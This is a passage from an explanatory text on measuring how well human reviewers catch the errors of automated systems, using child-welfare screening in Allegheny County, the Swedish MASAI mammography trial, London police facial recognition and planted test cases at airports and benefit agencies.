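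Baron and colleagues imagine a "supremely negligent" screener whose calls never lead to foster care. Every outcome for that screener's calls would be visible, and random assignment would make those calls representative of all calls. No such screener exists, but many come close, so the researchers plotted each screener's placement rate against the rate of new investigations and extended the line to a placement rate of zero. They estimated that 12.9% of Black children and 14.1% of white children would face a new investigation if none were placed in foster care.

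With those estimates, they could compare children with the same future risk, and they found that screeners sent Black children's cases to investigators 5 percentage points more often than white children's. The result hardly depends on how they drew the line, because only 2% of calls led to foster care. Even under extreme assumptions about the children whose outcomes are missing, the gap stays between about 4.95 and 5.1 points.

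Far more outcomes are missing in Allegheny if the question is what a visit would have found, because screeners left more than half of the reports in De-Arteaga's data uninvestigated. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) shows that an exact answer from this kind of comparison requires very strong assumptions, so a county would usually do better to report a range. Investigating a random sample of the overridden reports would require fewer assumptions but would put some families through visits that a screener thought unnecessary.

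### Families' objections and the county's replies

An unwarranted investigation itself harms a family. The 2024 county paper describes discussion groups in which 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, expressed mostly negative views of such tools. They felt that the tools widen surveillance and perpetuate racism, and some would have preferred to give the money to families. They also wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use the tools.

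Other critics worry that using records collected largely from poor people can automate discrimination by race, income or disability (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2023). A parent who gets treatment for depression through a public programme may appear in the county's data, while one who pays a private therapist may not.

Andrew and Lauren Hackney, parents with developmental disabilities whose baby daughter went into foster care, fear that the tool discriminated against them, the Associated Press reported. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer, filed a complaint with the US Justice Department for a father with an intellectual disability. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the department was scrutinising the tool, but the department doesn't appear to have announced a result. The American Civil Liberties Union analysed the tool in 2023 and found higher scores for households with disabled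 residents and higher investigation rates for Black families, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*.

Popular Science's *The DOJ is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families* reports that a county spokesman said he knew of no Justice Department complaints and declined to discuss the wider criticism. The 2024 paper gives a fuller reply. It considers the discussion groups' concerns unjustified and notes that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on shrinking racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to the charge of racism but not to disability, and a mother could accept it and still object to the county using her medical history to score her.

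The county also cites an independent ethics review, which found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. The county says that before the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and left one in four of the highest-risk cases uninvestigated. If the risk levels come from the tool's own model, this comparison is weaker evidence, because it would count screeners as mistaken even when they had good reasons to disagree with the model.

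Some of the criticism comes from screeners. The county paper cites interviews by Anna Kawakami and colleagues in which screeners didn't know what data went into the score or how much each item counted. Some reran the tool with slightly different details to work out how it scored cases. Some felt under pressure to follow it and thought the county discounted their feedback. The county accepts that screeners may be able to use the tool better. At the least, they need to know what the score already includes. Otherwise, a screener who finds an old drug charge in a father's file can't tell whether it is a reason to depart from the score or is already part of it.

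## Breast cancer screening: checking readings against later diagnoses

Allegheny County rarely finds out what would have happened to the children it didn't investigate. Breast screening programmes have better information, because when a radiologist misses a cancer, the woman often notices a lump later and sees a doctor. A programme can match its records with a cancer registry to count mistakes that none of its radiologists noticed. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women used this method to test whether AI could safely replace part of the human checking.

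### Two radiologists for every scan

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German version, in which the two radiologists read the images independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Double reading, which radiologists used long before AI, is a review gate because nobody gets the all-clear until two people have recorded a reading.

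The second reading finds more cancers. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* examined 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark and counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed within 24 months. The first reader had caught 63.7% of them, and double reading by two radiologists, with arbitration, had caught 73.9%.

A second reader can also overturn a correct first reading. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where second readers could see the marks made by a first reader, either a radiologist or an AI system. The second readers found the cancer in 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it, but dismissed the cancer in 13 of the 316 readings where the first reader had marked it correctly.

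### How the Swedish trial used AI

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial ran at four sites in southwest Sweden. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. From April 2021 to December 2022, software randomly assigned half the women to ordinary double reading and half to reading with AI. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it.

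| Risk score | Radiologists who read the scan | AI marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

A radiologist read every scan, whatever its score, and only radiologists could recall a woman. They could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together. When a scan had two readers, the second could see the first reader's assessment, as is usual in that part of Sweden.

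Readers knew the AI's risk score from the start, but they looked at the images without its marks before switching them on. Lång and colleagues intended the score to influence readers, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew to be low-risk and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

The software flagged about 1% of scans as extra high risk, and readers had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that readers recalled only 38.9% of them, an override rate of 61%. Later diagnoses can show whether the readers were right, at least for cancers that appear during follow-up.

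### Counting the cancers that readers missed

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The MASAI researchers found these cancers through follow-up after screening, so the count doesn't depend on whether a reader recorded any doubt.

Researchers can use interval cancers to calculate sensitivity, the medical name for what the benefit agency example called recall. (In screening, "recall" means asking a woman back.) ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that with AI, readers detected 338 cancers at screening and 82 more appeared as interval cancers. Without AI, the figures were 262 and 93.

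With AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Some interval cancers grow quickly after a scan that was truly clear, and others are too faint to see, so not every one is a reader's mistake. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. By that estimate, about 19 to 28 of the 93 women with interval cancers in the group without AI would have had signs that readers could plainly see.

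The method is also slow. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the results came out in January 2026, by which time hospitals could buy newer software. Lång and colleagues planned to store the mammograms to run updated versions of the software on the same images. That would test the software quickly, but it wouldn't show how radiologists respond to it.

### What the trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with earlier results on false alarms and workload from Hernström and colleagues. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how far chance could have moved each figure. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom readers cleared.

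| | With AI | Double reading without AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | p = 0.031 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | Ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | p = 0.88 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% (1.4–1.6) | 1.4% (1.3–1.6) | Ratio 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
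| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |

ecancer reports that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. The trial doesn't establish that. The difference is 11 women, and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show something more modest, that AI wouldn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they succeeded. For a programme that is short of radiologists, this is still a very useful result, because it came with far fewer readings.

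The workload figure is based on the number of readings, not hours, and has no published confidence interval. In the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues estimated that one radiologist would have taken 4.6 months less to read the AI group's scans, based on an assumed rate of 50 scans an hour rather than measured reading times.

All the readings took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system, and most of the radiologists were experienced. A programme with newer staff might get different results.

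### Cancers that never surface

Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, but by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, and doctors diagnosed only 11 fewer in that group afterwards.

Chance may explain part of the gap of 65. AI may also have found some cancers early, in which case similar cancers are growing undetected in the group without AI and will appear later. Others might never have caused trouble. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it harms the woman, who may have unnecessary surgery.

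The gap matters for sensitivity because each extra cancer found at screening counts as a success. Suppose that the AI group really had only 355 cancers that mattered, like the other group, and that all 82 interval cancers were among them:

(355 − 82) / 355 = 76.9%

The advantage over double reading would then shrink from 6.7 percentage points to 3.1, which shows how much of the improvement depends on cancers whose future course is unknown. The lower figure isn't a better estimate than the published one, because finding a dangerous cancer two years early is very valuable.

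Hernström and colleagues report a somewhat reassuring result for in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. These are a particular worry because low-grade ones may never progress, but each group had only three lowest-grade cases of the most common type. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers in the AI group were grade I, which usually grow slowly. The next screening round should help show whether AI mostly found dangerous cancers early. If it did, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group in that round. Kristina Lång told ecancer that studies of future rounds are still needed.

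Conversely, if a radiologist misses a slow-growing cancer that causes no symptoms for two years, the trial counts that reading as a correct all-clear. Both groups' sensitivity could therefore be lower than reported.

### When the AI is wrong

MASAI measured the combined performance of radiologists and AI, which was good on average. A smaller experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested what happens when the AI makes a mistake. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

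| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the AI suggested a wrong rating, they gave the wrong rating less often than their colleagues did, but still more than half the time. An inexperienced reader checking this system would have failed to correct about four in five of its errors.

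A radiologist can choose the wrong BI-RADS category and still order the right tests, so these percentages don't measure missed cancers. The experiment also had no readings without AI, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to read with or without it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI, but in only 23.3% when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

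In MASAI, by contrast, readers rejected most of the extra-high-risk flags, and false alarms hardly rose. The task also differed, since Transpara gave readers a risk score and marks, not a finished answer to copy. Lång and colleagues still warn that readers may come to rely on AI too much once studies have shown it to be safe.

Labelling the first reading as a person's or an AI system's may help second readers correct errors. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected an error in 13.6% of cases when they didn't know which it was, and in 19.1% when the researchers told them. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading from the AI as an equally wrong one from a colleague.

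### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

A stronger remedy is to make radiologists record their own reading before the software shows them the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers straight away. The other eight recorded provisional answers, which they could revise after seeing the AI's.

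| | AI shown immediately | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover findings on which experts usually agree, so their reference answers are more reliable. Answering first seems to have made radiologists less likely to follow the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 90% when radiologists answered first and 91% when they didn't, while the AI alone scored 94%.

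Radiologists who gave their answer before seeing the AI's changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. Having committed to an answer, they may have favored it much as other readers favor the AI's. A review screen could prompt for a reason whenever the two answers differ, so that keeping the first answer takes as much thought as changing it.

The evidence on time is mixed. Fogliato's two groups both averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could easily have missed a difference. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a review of research on lung scans, found that reporting took longer when radiologists consulted the AI after their own reading and less time when they used it alongside. In the two studies that compared the methods directly, consulting the AI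 afterwards raised sensitivity by about 2 percentage points.

German screening centres have tried a cheaper version, which interrupts the radiologist only when there is a serious disagreement. Eisemann and colleagues call it a "safety net". The radiologist reads the scan, and if she finds nothing suspicious in a scan that the AI rates as highly suspicious, an alert shows her where to look. Among 260,739 women, this happened as follows:

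| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Software showed an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors confirmed cancer | 204 |

These 204 women had cancers that at least one radiologist had initially missed. The second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Scans that triggered a safety-net alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for scans the AI had classed as neither normal nor highly suspicious. Fewer than 1% of women's scans triggered an alert, so the extra minute was probably manageable for the programme.

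The first readings weren't entirely independent, because the software had already tagged some scans as normal in the radiologists' worklist. Radiologists also chose which scans to read with AI, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. They rejected 1,156 alerts. To learn how many of those rejections were mistakes, the programme would need to look for interval cancers among the women whose scans triggered those alerts.

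### Monitoring AI against radiologists' reports

Hospitals can't wait three years to discover that an AI system has stopped working properly. A quicker check is to compare its outputs with radiologists' final reports. The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI for this purpose. Participating hospitals submit AI outputs with information from the matching reports, and can track agreement over time and compare it with other sites. If agreement drops sharply the week after a hospital installs a new scanner, someone should investigate, whether the fault lies with the software or the readers.

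*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) made a similar comparison for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases where it found no clot and 84% of those where it found one. The study interprets the varied patterns of agreement as a sign of active judgment. That may be true of the positive findings, where the AI gives the radiologist something specific to check. Agreement on negative findings is harder to interpret because the AI and the radiologist may have missed the same clots. The study also links scans to follow-up imaging, which could reveal some of these shared misses.

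Like the benefit caseworkers' decisions, a final report is a worse reference answer if its author saw the AI output first. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by the College and four other radiology societies, warns that automation bias can weaken readers' ability to oversee AI.

Suppose an AI system reads 2,000 scans and gets 100 wrong, so its true accuracy is 95%. Suppose also that radiologists never change a correct output.

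| | Attentive radiologists | Deferential radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors they correct | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong final reports | 20 | 80 |
| Agreement between AI and reports | 96% | 99% |

The hospital with the deferential radiologists appears to have the better AI system, although four times as many of its patients get a wrong report. If a hospital's radiologists gradually became less careful, its agreement rate would rise, so people watching for a drop would miss the problem.

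Recording the radiologist's reading first would also help here, even if it improved diagnosis only slightly. The hospital could compare the AI with that first reading, which the AI hadn't influenced, and use the final report to see what the radiologist changed. The first reading can still be wrong, and the worked example below shows how to correct for an imperfect reference answer. Where a biopsy or later diagnosis exists, the hospital should use that as the reference answer instead.

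Later diagnoses become more important if programmes stop having people read low-risk scans. In the German study, the software tagged 154,891 scans in the AI group as normal, and reading them led to 1,905 recalls but only 20 confirmed cancers. Programmes therefore have a reason to skip reading such scans. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a March 2026 study in which radiologists did not read about two-thirds of the scans. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by nearly as much. Without a radiologist's report to compare with the AI's output on those scans, a programme has to wait for interval cancers to find out what the AI missed.

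## Police facial recognition: checking alerts and planting known cases

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) can count the alerts that its facial recognition system raises, but not the wanted people it misses. A later diagnosis may reveal a cancer that a radiologist missed, but when a police camera fails to recognise a wanted man in a crowd, usually nobody learns that he was there. To estimate how many it misses, someone has to send known people past the cameras. Organisations can test human reviewers in a similar way, by deliberately giving them errors to catch.

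### From a passing face to a stop

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, describes the steps. The software turns each face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and scores how similar the template is to each one on the watchlist. If a score exceeds a threshold that the police have set, an alert goes to an officer nearby. The officer reviews the match and decides whether to speak to the person. (EU law generally asks for two people to confirm such a match.)

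The officer is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because nothing happens to the passer-by unless the officer acts. But there may be little record of the stop. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology, asked the Mayor whether people could get a record of being stopped. The Mayor replied that police don't have to make one when they stop and speak to someone. The Met can therefore have an accurate count of its alerts without knowing why an officer believed a particular match.

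### Errors per face and errors per alert

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) summarises the force's first annual report, which covers September 2024 to September 2025. Deployments led to 962 arrests. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 10 false alerts, a rate the Met gives as 0.0003%.

Slightly newer counts cover the calendar year 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts, again from more than three million faces. Garbett counts 1,130 arrests and 925 people whom officers stopped but took no further action against, which implies at least 2,055 alerts. There are two ways to turn the 12 false alerts into a rate:

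12 / 3,000,000 faces = 0.0004%, or 1 in 250,000

12 / 2,055 alerts = 0.6%, or 1 in 171

The second rate is more than a thousand times the first, though both are based on the same 12 mistakes. The rate per face is the chance that the system wrongly flags a given passer-by. An officer checking an alert needs the rate per alert, which is the chance that the system has flagged the wrong person. Precision is one minus this rate, so by these counts the Met's alerts are about 99.4% precise.

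Facial recognition can have a low false alert rate per face and still produce useless alerts, as a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations shows. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) gives the results up to June.

| | Met, 2025 | Rail trial, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | Over 3,000,000 | Over 330,000 |
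| Alerts | At least 2,055 | 1 |
| False alerts | 12 | 1 |
| False alerts per face | 0.0004% | 0.0003% |
| False alerts per alert | 0.6% | 100% |

The rail system had a slightly lower rate of false alerts per face scanned than the Met's headline figure, although its only alert was wrong. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, with still only one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. One alert is far too few to estimate precision, but this case shows that the false-alert rate per face is a very poor guide to precision.

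Neither rate covers the 925 people whom officers stopped without taking further action. Most of these alerts were presumably correct, because a watchlist includes people the police want to check as well as people they want to arrest. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had breached their conditions. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objects that most of the people the system flags are not wanted for arrest. Making the system more accurate wouldn't resolve this objection, because it concerns who is on the watchlist.

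### Eight of the ten were black

Eight of the 10 people in the annual report's false alerts were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Big Brother Watch called this "disturbing". The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalance was "not statistically significant".

Ten cases is a small sample, but whether chance could easily explain eight out of ten depends on the proportion expected without bias. Black people made up 13.5% of London's population in the 2021 census. If they made up the same share of the people at risk of a false alert, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about four times in a million. If they made up half, it would do so about 5% of the time. The Met's claim is therefore plausible only if Black people made up a much larger share of those at risk than of Londoners as a whole.

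The people scanned may have been less white than London's population as a whole. Garbett reports that 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025 were in wards where the white share of the population was below the London average. The composition of the watchlist also matters, because the software can only mistake a passer-by for someone on it. A watchlist with many young black men would probably produce more false alerts for young black men, even if the software treated every group alike.

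South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the Met attributes the racial imbalance in false alerts to where it puts the cameras. Critics dispute this explanation. If the Met is right, the software may be fair, but black Londoners still bear more of its mistakes because of police decisions. To separate the effect of camera placement from that of the software, the Met would need to compare false alerts with the ethnicity of the people scanned and of those on the watchlist.

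### People who never trigger an alert

When the software fails to recognise someone on the watchlist, officers have no match to review and the log has no entry. As an invented example, suppose the police run two deployments and each produces 54 correct alerts.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist members who walked past | 60 | 540 |
| Correct alerts | 54 | 54 |
| Missed | 6 | 486 |
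| Recall | 90% | 10% |

The logs would be identical because they contain only the second row. The rail trial has the same problem. It produced no correct alerts, which could mean that nobody on the watchlist used those stations or that the system missed everyone who did.

An auditor also can't look for the missed people later, because the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it doesn't match, as the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) explains. This is an important protection for the millions of people who aren't on a watchlist, and the police shouldn't give it up to get better statistics.

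The alternative is to plant known cases and measure what percentage are found. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, describes a 2025 cybersecurity competition in which AI systems searched software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%. They also found 18 real flaws that had not been planted, but calculating a percentage for those would require knowing how many real flaws the software contained.

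### Volunteers on the watchlist

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used this method to test the Metropolitan Police's system. According to the force, the test plan was designed to identify any effects related to race, age and sex. Tony Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) reports the results. The laboratory recruited about 400 volunteers of different ages and ethnic groups, put their photographs on a watchlist, and had them walk past the cameras among members of the public. Because the researchers knew when a volunteer had passed, they could count every failure to raise an alert.

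| Threshold | What the laboratory found |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | The system recognised volunteers 89% of the time, with no statistically significant differences by ethnicity or sex |
| 0.58 and 0.56 | More false alerts, with significantly more of them for black people than for white or Asian people |

At the 0.60 threshold, the system wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 passers-by when the watchlist had 10,000 people on it, and about 1 in 60,000 when it had 1,000. A longer list gives the software more faces to confuse someone with. This matters in London because, as Garbett points out, nearly every watchlist has been larger than the one before it.

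The Met says it never sets the threshold below 0.60 and typically uses 0.64. That helps explain why its false-alert rate per face is so much lower than the laboratory's. The rate may also be lower because the Met can count an alert as false only if somebody discovers the mistake. A stricter threshold misses more people, so recall in London is probably below 89%. Quoting the 89% alongside the Met's 0.0003% false-alert rate combines the better results from two different settings.

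Even at 89%, the misses add up. If about 2,000 correct alerts represent 89% of the watchlist members who walked past, the cameras missed about 250 others:

2,000 / 0.89 − 2,000 = 247

The volunteers also had no reason to hide their faces. A man who has avoided the courts for ten years may wear a cap, and the police may have only an old photograph of him.

The laboratory's finding on fairness is less certain than the Met suggests. The force says the system is "accurate and balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender" at the thresholds it uses. Pete Fussey, a criminologist who led an independent review of the Met's early trials, told the Guardian in 2025 that the sample was too small to support such claims. He has a strong point about false alerts, which are so rare at a strict threshold that even a large difference between groups could fail to reach statistical significance. The evidence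 against the lower thresholds is firmer and is a good reason for the Met never to use them.

### Shaun Thompson and the High Court

On 23 February 2024, the system flagged Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old black man, near London Bridge as he was on his way home from volunteering. The software had matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. According to Garbett, they held him for 30 minutes and let him go after he showed them a photo of his passport.

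The officers had compared the man in front of them with the picture, which is the check the system relies on. But brothers look alike to people as well as to software. The system's false alerts are for people who resemble someone on the watchlist, so officers have to check the faces that are hardest to tell apart.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court, arguing that its policy left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had found similar faults in a South Wales Police policy. The High Court dismissed the new claim on 21 April 2026. It held that the Met's policy limits discretion sufficiently because it restricts deployments to three kinds of situation, sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment.

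Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said the judgment shows that "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design from the beginning." The court made no such finding about accuracy. It said it was not concerned with the technology's merits as a policing tool and refused to admit expert reports that dealt partly with effectiveness. The claim concerned only the policy of September 2024, which came after Thompson's stop. The claimants also hadn't argued that the policy was disproportionate or breached the Met's equality duty.

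The Met argues that the technology works, citing more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024. It says that trained officers review every alert before acting and that no false alert in 2025 led to an arrest. Critics say that a scan treats everyone in the street as a suspect. Big Brother Watch plans to use an appeal to seek strict limits that would reserve the cameras for the most serious cases. The two sides disagree more about whether the arrests justify scanning millions of people than about the number of errors.

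No act of Parliament deals specifically with live facial recognition, so the police rely on their common-law powers to prevent and detect crime, together with data protection law and their own policies. That is likely to change, as the government says in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, that it intends to legislate and to create an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. This body could require regular tests with volunteers, so that the public would know how many people the cameras miss.

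### False guns in real bags

The Met's counts also give a rough idea of how well officers catch the system's mistakes. Officers spoke to six of the 10 people in the annual report's false alerts and didn't stop the other four. If they left those four alone because they saw that the faces differed, their catch rate was 40%. But an officer may have lost someone in the crowd, and with only 10 cases the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%.

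Airports can test their staff without waiting for real errors. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat. The software then displays a message showing whether she caught or missed the test image, and logs the result. She can look at the bag again without the false image, in case it contains a real threat.

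The airport knows how many threats it inserted, so it can calculate the share that screeners caught. A real weapon that a screener misses leaves no entry in the log, just like a wanted man whom the camera fails to recognise.

The airport needs many inserted images to judge one screener. Suppose a screener catches 14 out of 20. Her catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so she could be one of the airport's worst screeners or one of its best. If she catches 140 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) likewise found that airports have to combine results over a long period before individual scores become reliable.

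### Why people miss rare errors

Real weapons are very rare in luggage, and rarity itself makes people worse at finding things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. They asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a little like X-rays of bags, and varied only how often a tool was present.

| Share of images with a tool | Share of tools that people missed |
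|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, people missed them more than four times as often as when half of the images contained one. Someone who has looked at 200 images without finding anything tends to stop searching sooner and to need stronger evidence before reporting a tool.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) challenged this explanation in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. They suspected that people got into the habit of pressing "no" and often noticed the target a moment too late. When people could correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tested the idea with more realistic images of bags. People still missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare, even when they could correct their answers. Hasty answers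 may explain the result for simple images but don't seem to explain it for difficult ones.

The effect also appears in professionals. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues found it in newly trained airport screeners, and *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reported it in radiologists. Evans and colleagues slipped mammograms with known cancers into a clinic's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of them. In a separate test session where half of the mammograms showed cancer, radiologists missed 12% of the same cancers.

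Papesh and Goldinger (2014) found a similar effect with faces in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*. People comparing two photographs were more likely to mistake two different people for the same person when mismatches were rare. A police officer checking alerts in London does the same task. Only about 1 in 171 of those alerts is false, so false alerts are rarer than the tools were in Wolfe's hardest condition.

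This is a problem for human review in general, because as an AI system improves, its errors become rarer and reviewers miss a larger share of them. The total number of errors that get through can still fall. If a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and reviewers miss 16%, 16 errors get through. If it makes 10 and they miss 30%, only 3 do. But an agency can't assume that the catch rate it measured for its reviewers when the system was new still holds after several upgrades.

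### Planting errors in Lund's queue

The agency handling Peter Lund's housing benefit could also test its caseworkers with planted cases. The main danger is that a planted error might take effect. If a caseworker accepts a false recommendation to refuse a claim, a real person could lose money.

The safest planted case is a claim from an invented person, with its own bank statements and payment history, so that nobody's claim waits while the test runs. The decision service, which sends the letters, needs a rule against releasing the output of a planted case, whatever the caseworker decides. The service must be able to read the mark that identifies the case, but the caseworker must not see it. Before using real test cases, the agency should check the rule with a letter addressed to its own office.

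If the agency alters a real claim instead, it should follow the airports' example. Once the caseworker has decided, the software removes the false output, notifies her of the test and returns the genuine claim for her to review from the beginning. Staff should also keep planted cases out of the override rate, the payment statistics and any data used to train the model. Otherwise, the next version of the model could learn from invented mistakes.

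The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A loan repayment counted as earnings would test whether the caseworker reads payment references, whereas a June income of $19 million for Lund would test only whether she is paying attention. The agency can find realistic examples among errors that successful appeals or senior staff have already confirmed, although this leaves out kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.

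Ghanem proposes a ratio that can show whether planted errors are too easy. It divides a checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently. Suppose caseworkers miss 20% of the planted errors, but an investigation of a random sample of real refusals shows that they missed 50% of the system's own:

50% / 20% = 2.5

A ratio of 1 would mean that the planted errors were about as hard to catch as the real ones. At 2.5, a report that caseworkers catch 80% of errors would be badly misleading. The real errors may be harder to catch because the caseworkers read the system's explanation first and found it convincing, or because some claims confuse both people and software, as Thompson's resemblance to his brother did. The investigation is expensive, but the agency needs one occasionally to check its planted cases. The example below combines the two kinds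 of evidence.

Some planted cases should contain correct recommendations. A caseworker who rejects everything would catch every planted error, and only the correct cases would show that she also rejects good recommendations.

The agency should tell its caseworkers that it plants cases, roughly how often, and what it does with the results, without revealing which cases they are. Secret tests might measure ordinary behaviour a little better, but caseworkers would probably find out and might then treat any odd claim as a trick rather than as a person who needs help. Caseworkers will also have a reason to warn each other about planted cases if managers punish them for a few misses. The results are more useful for finding errors that many caseworkers miss, which may point to a badly designed screen or too little time.

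Planting errors can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recommended refusals are wrong. If the agency adds 50 planted errors, the share of wrong recommendations in the queue rises from 1% to 5.7%, and caseworkers may become more alert because they find errors more often. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people catch more of the rare ones afterwards. That is a good reason to keep planting cases, but it also means that the agency can't keep quoting the catch rate from the tests if it stops running them.

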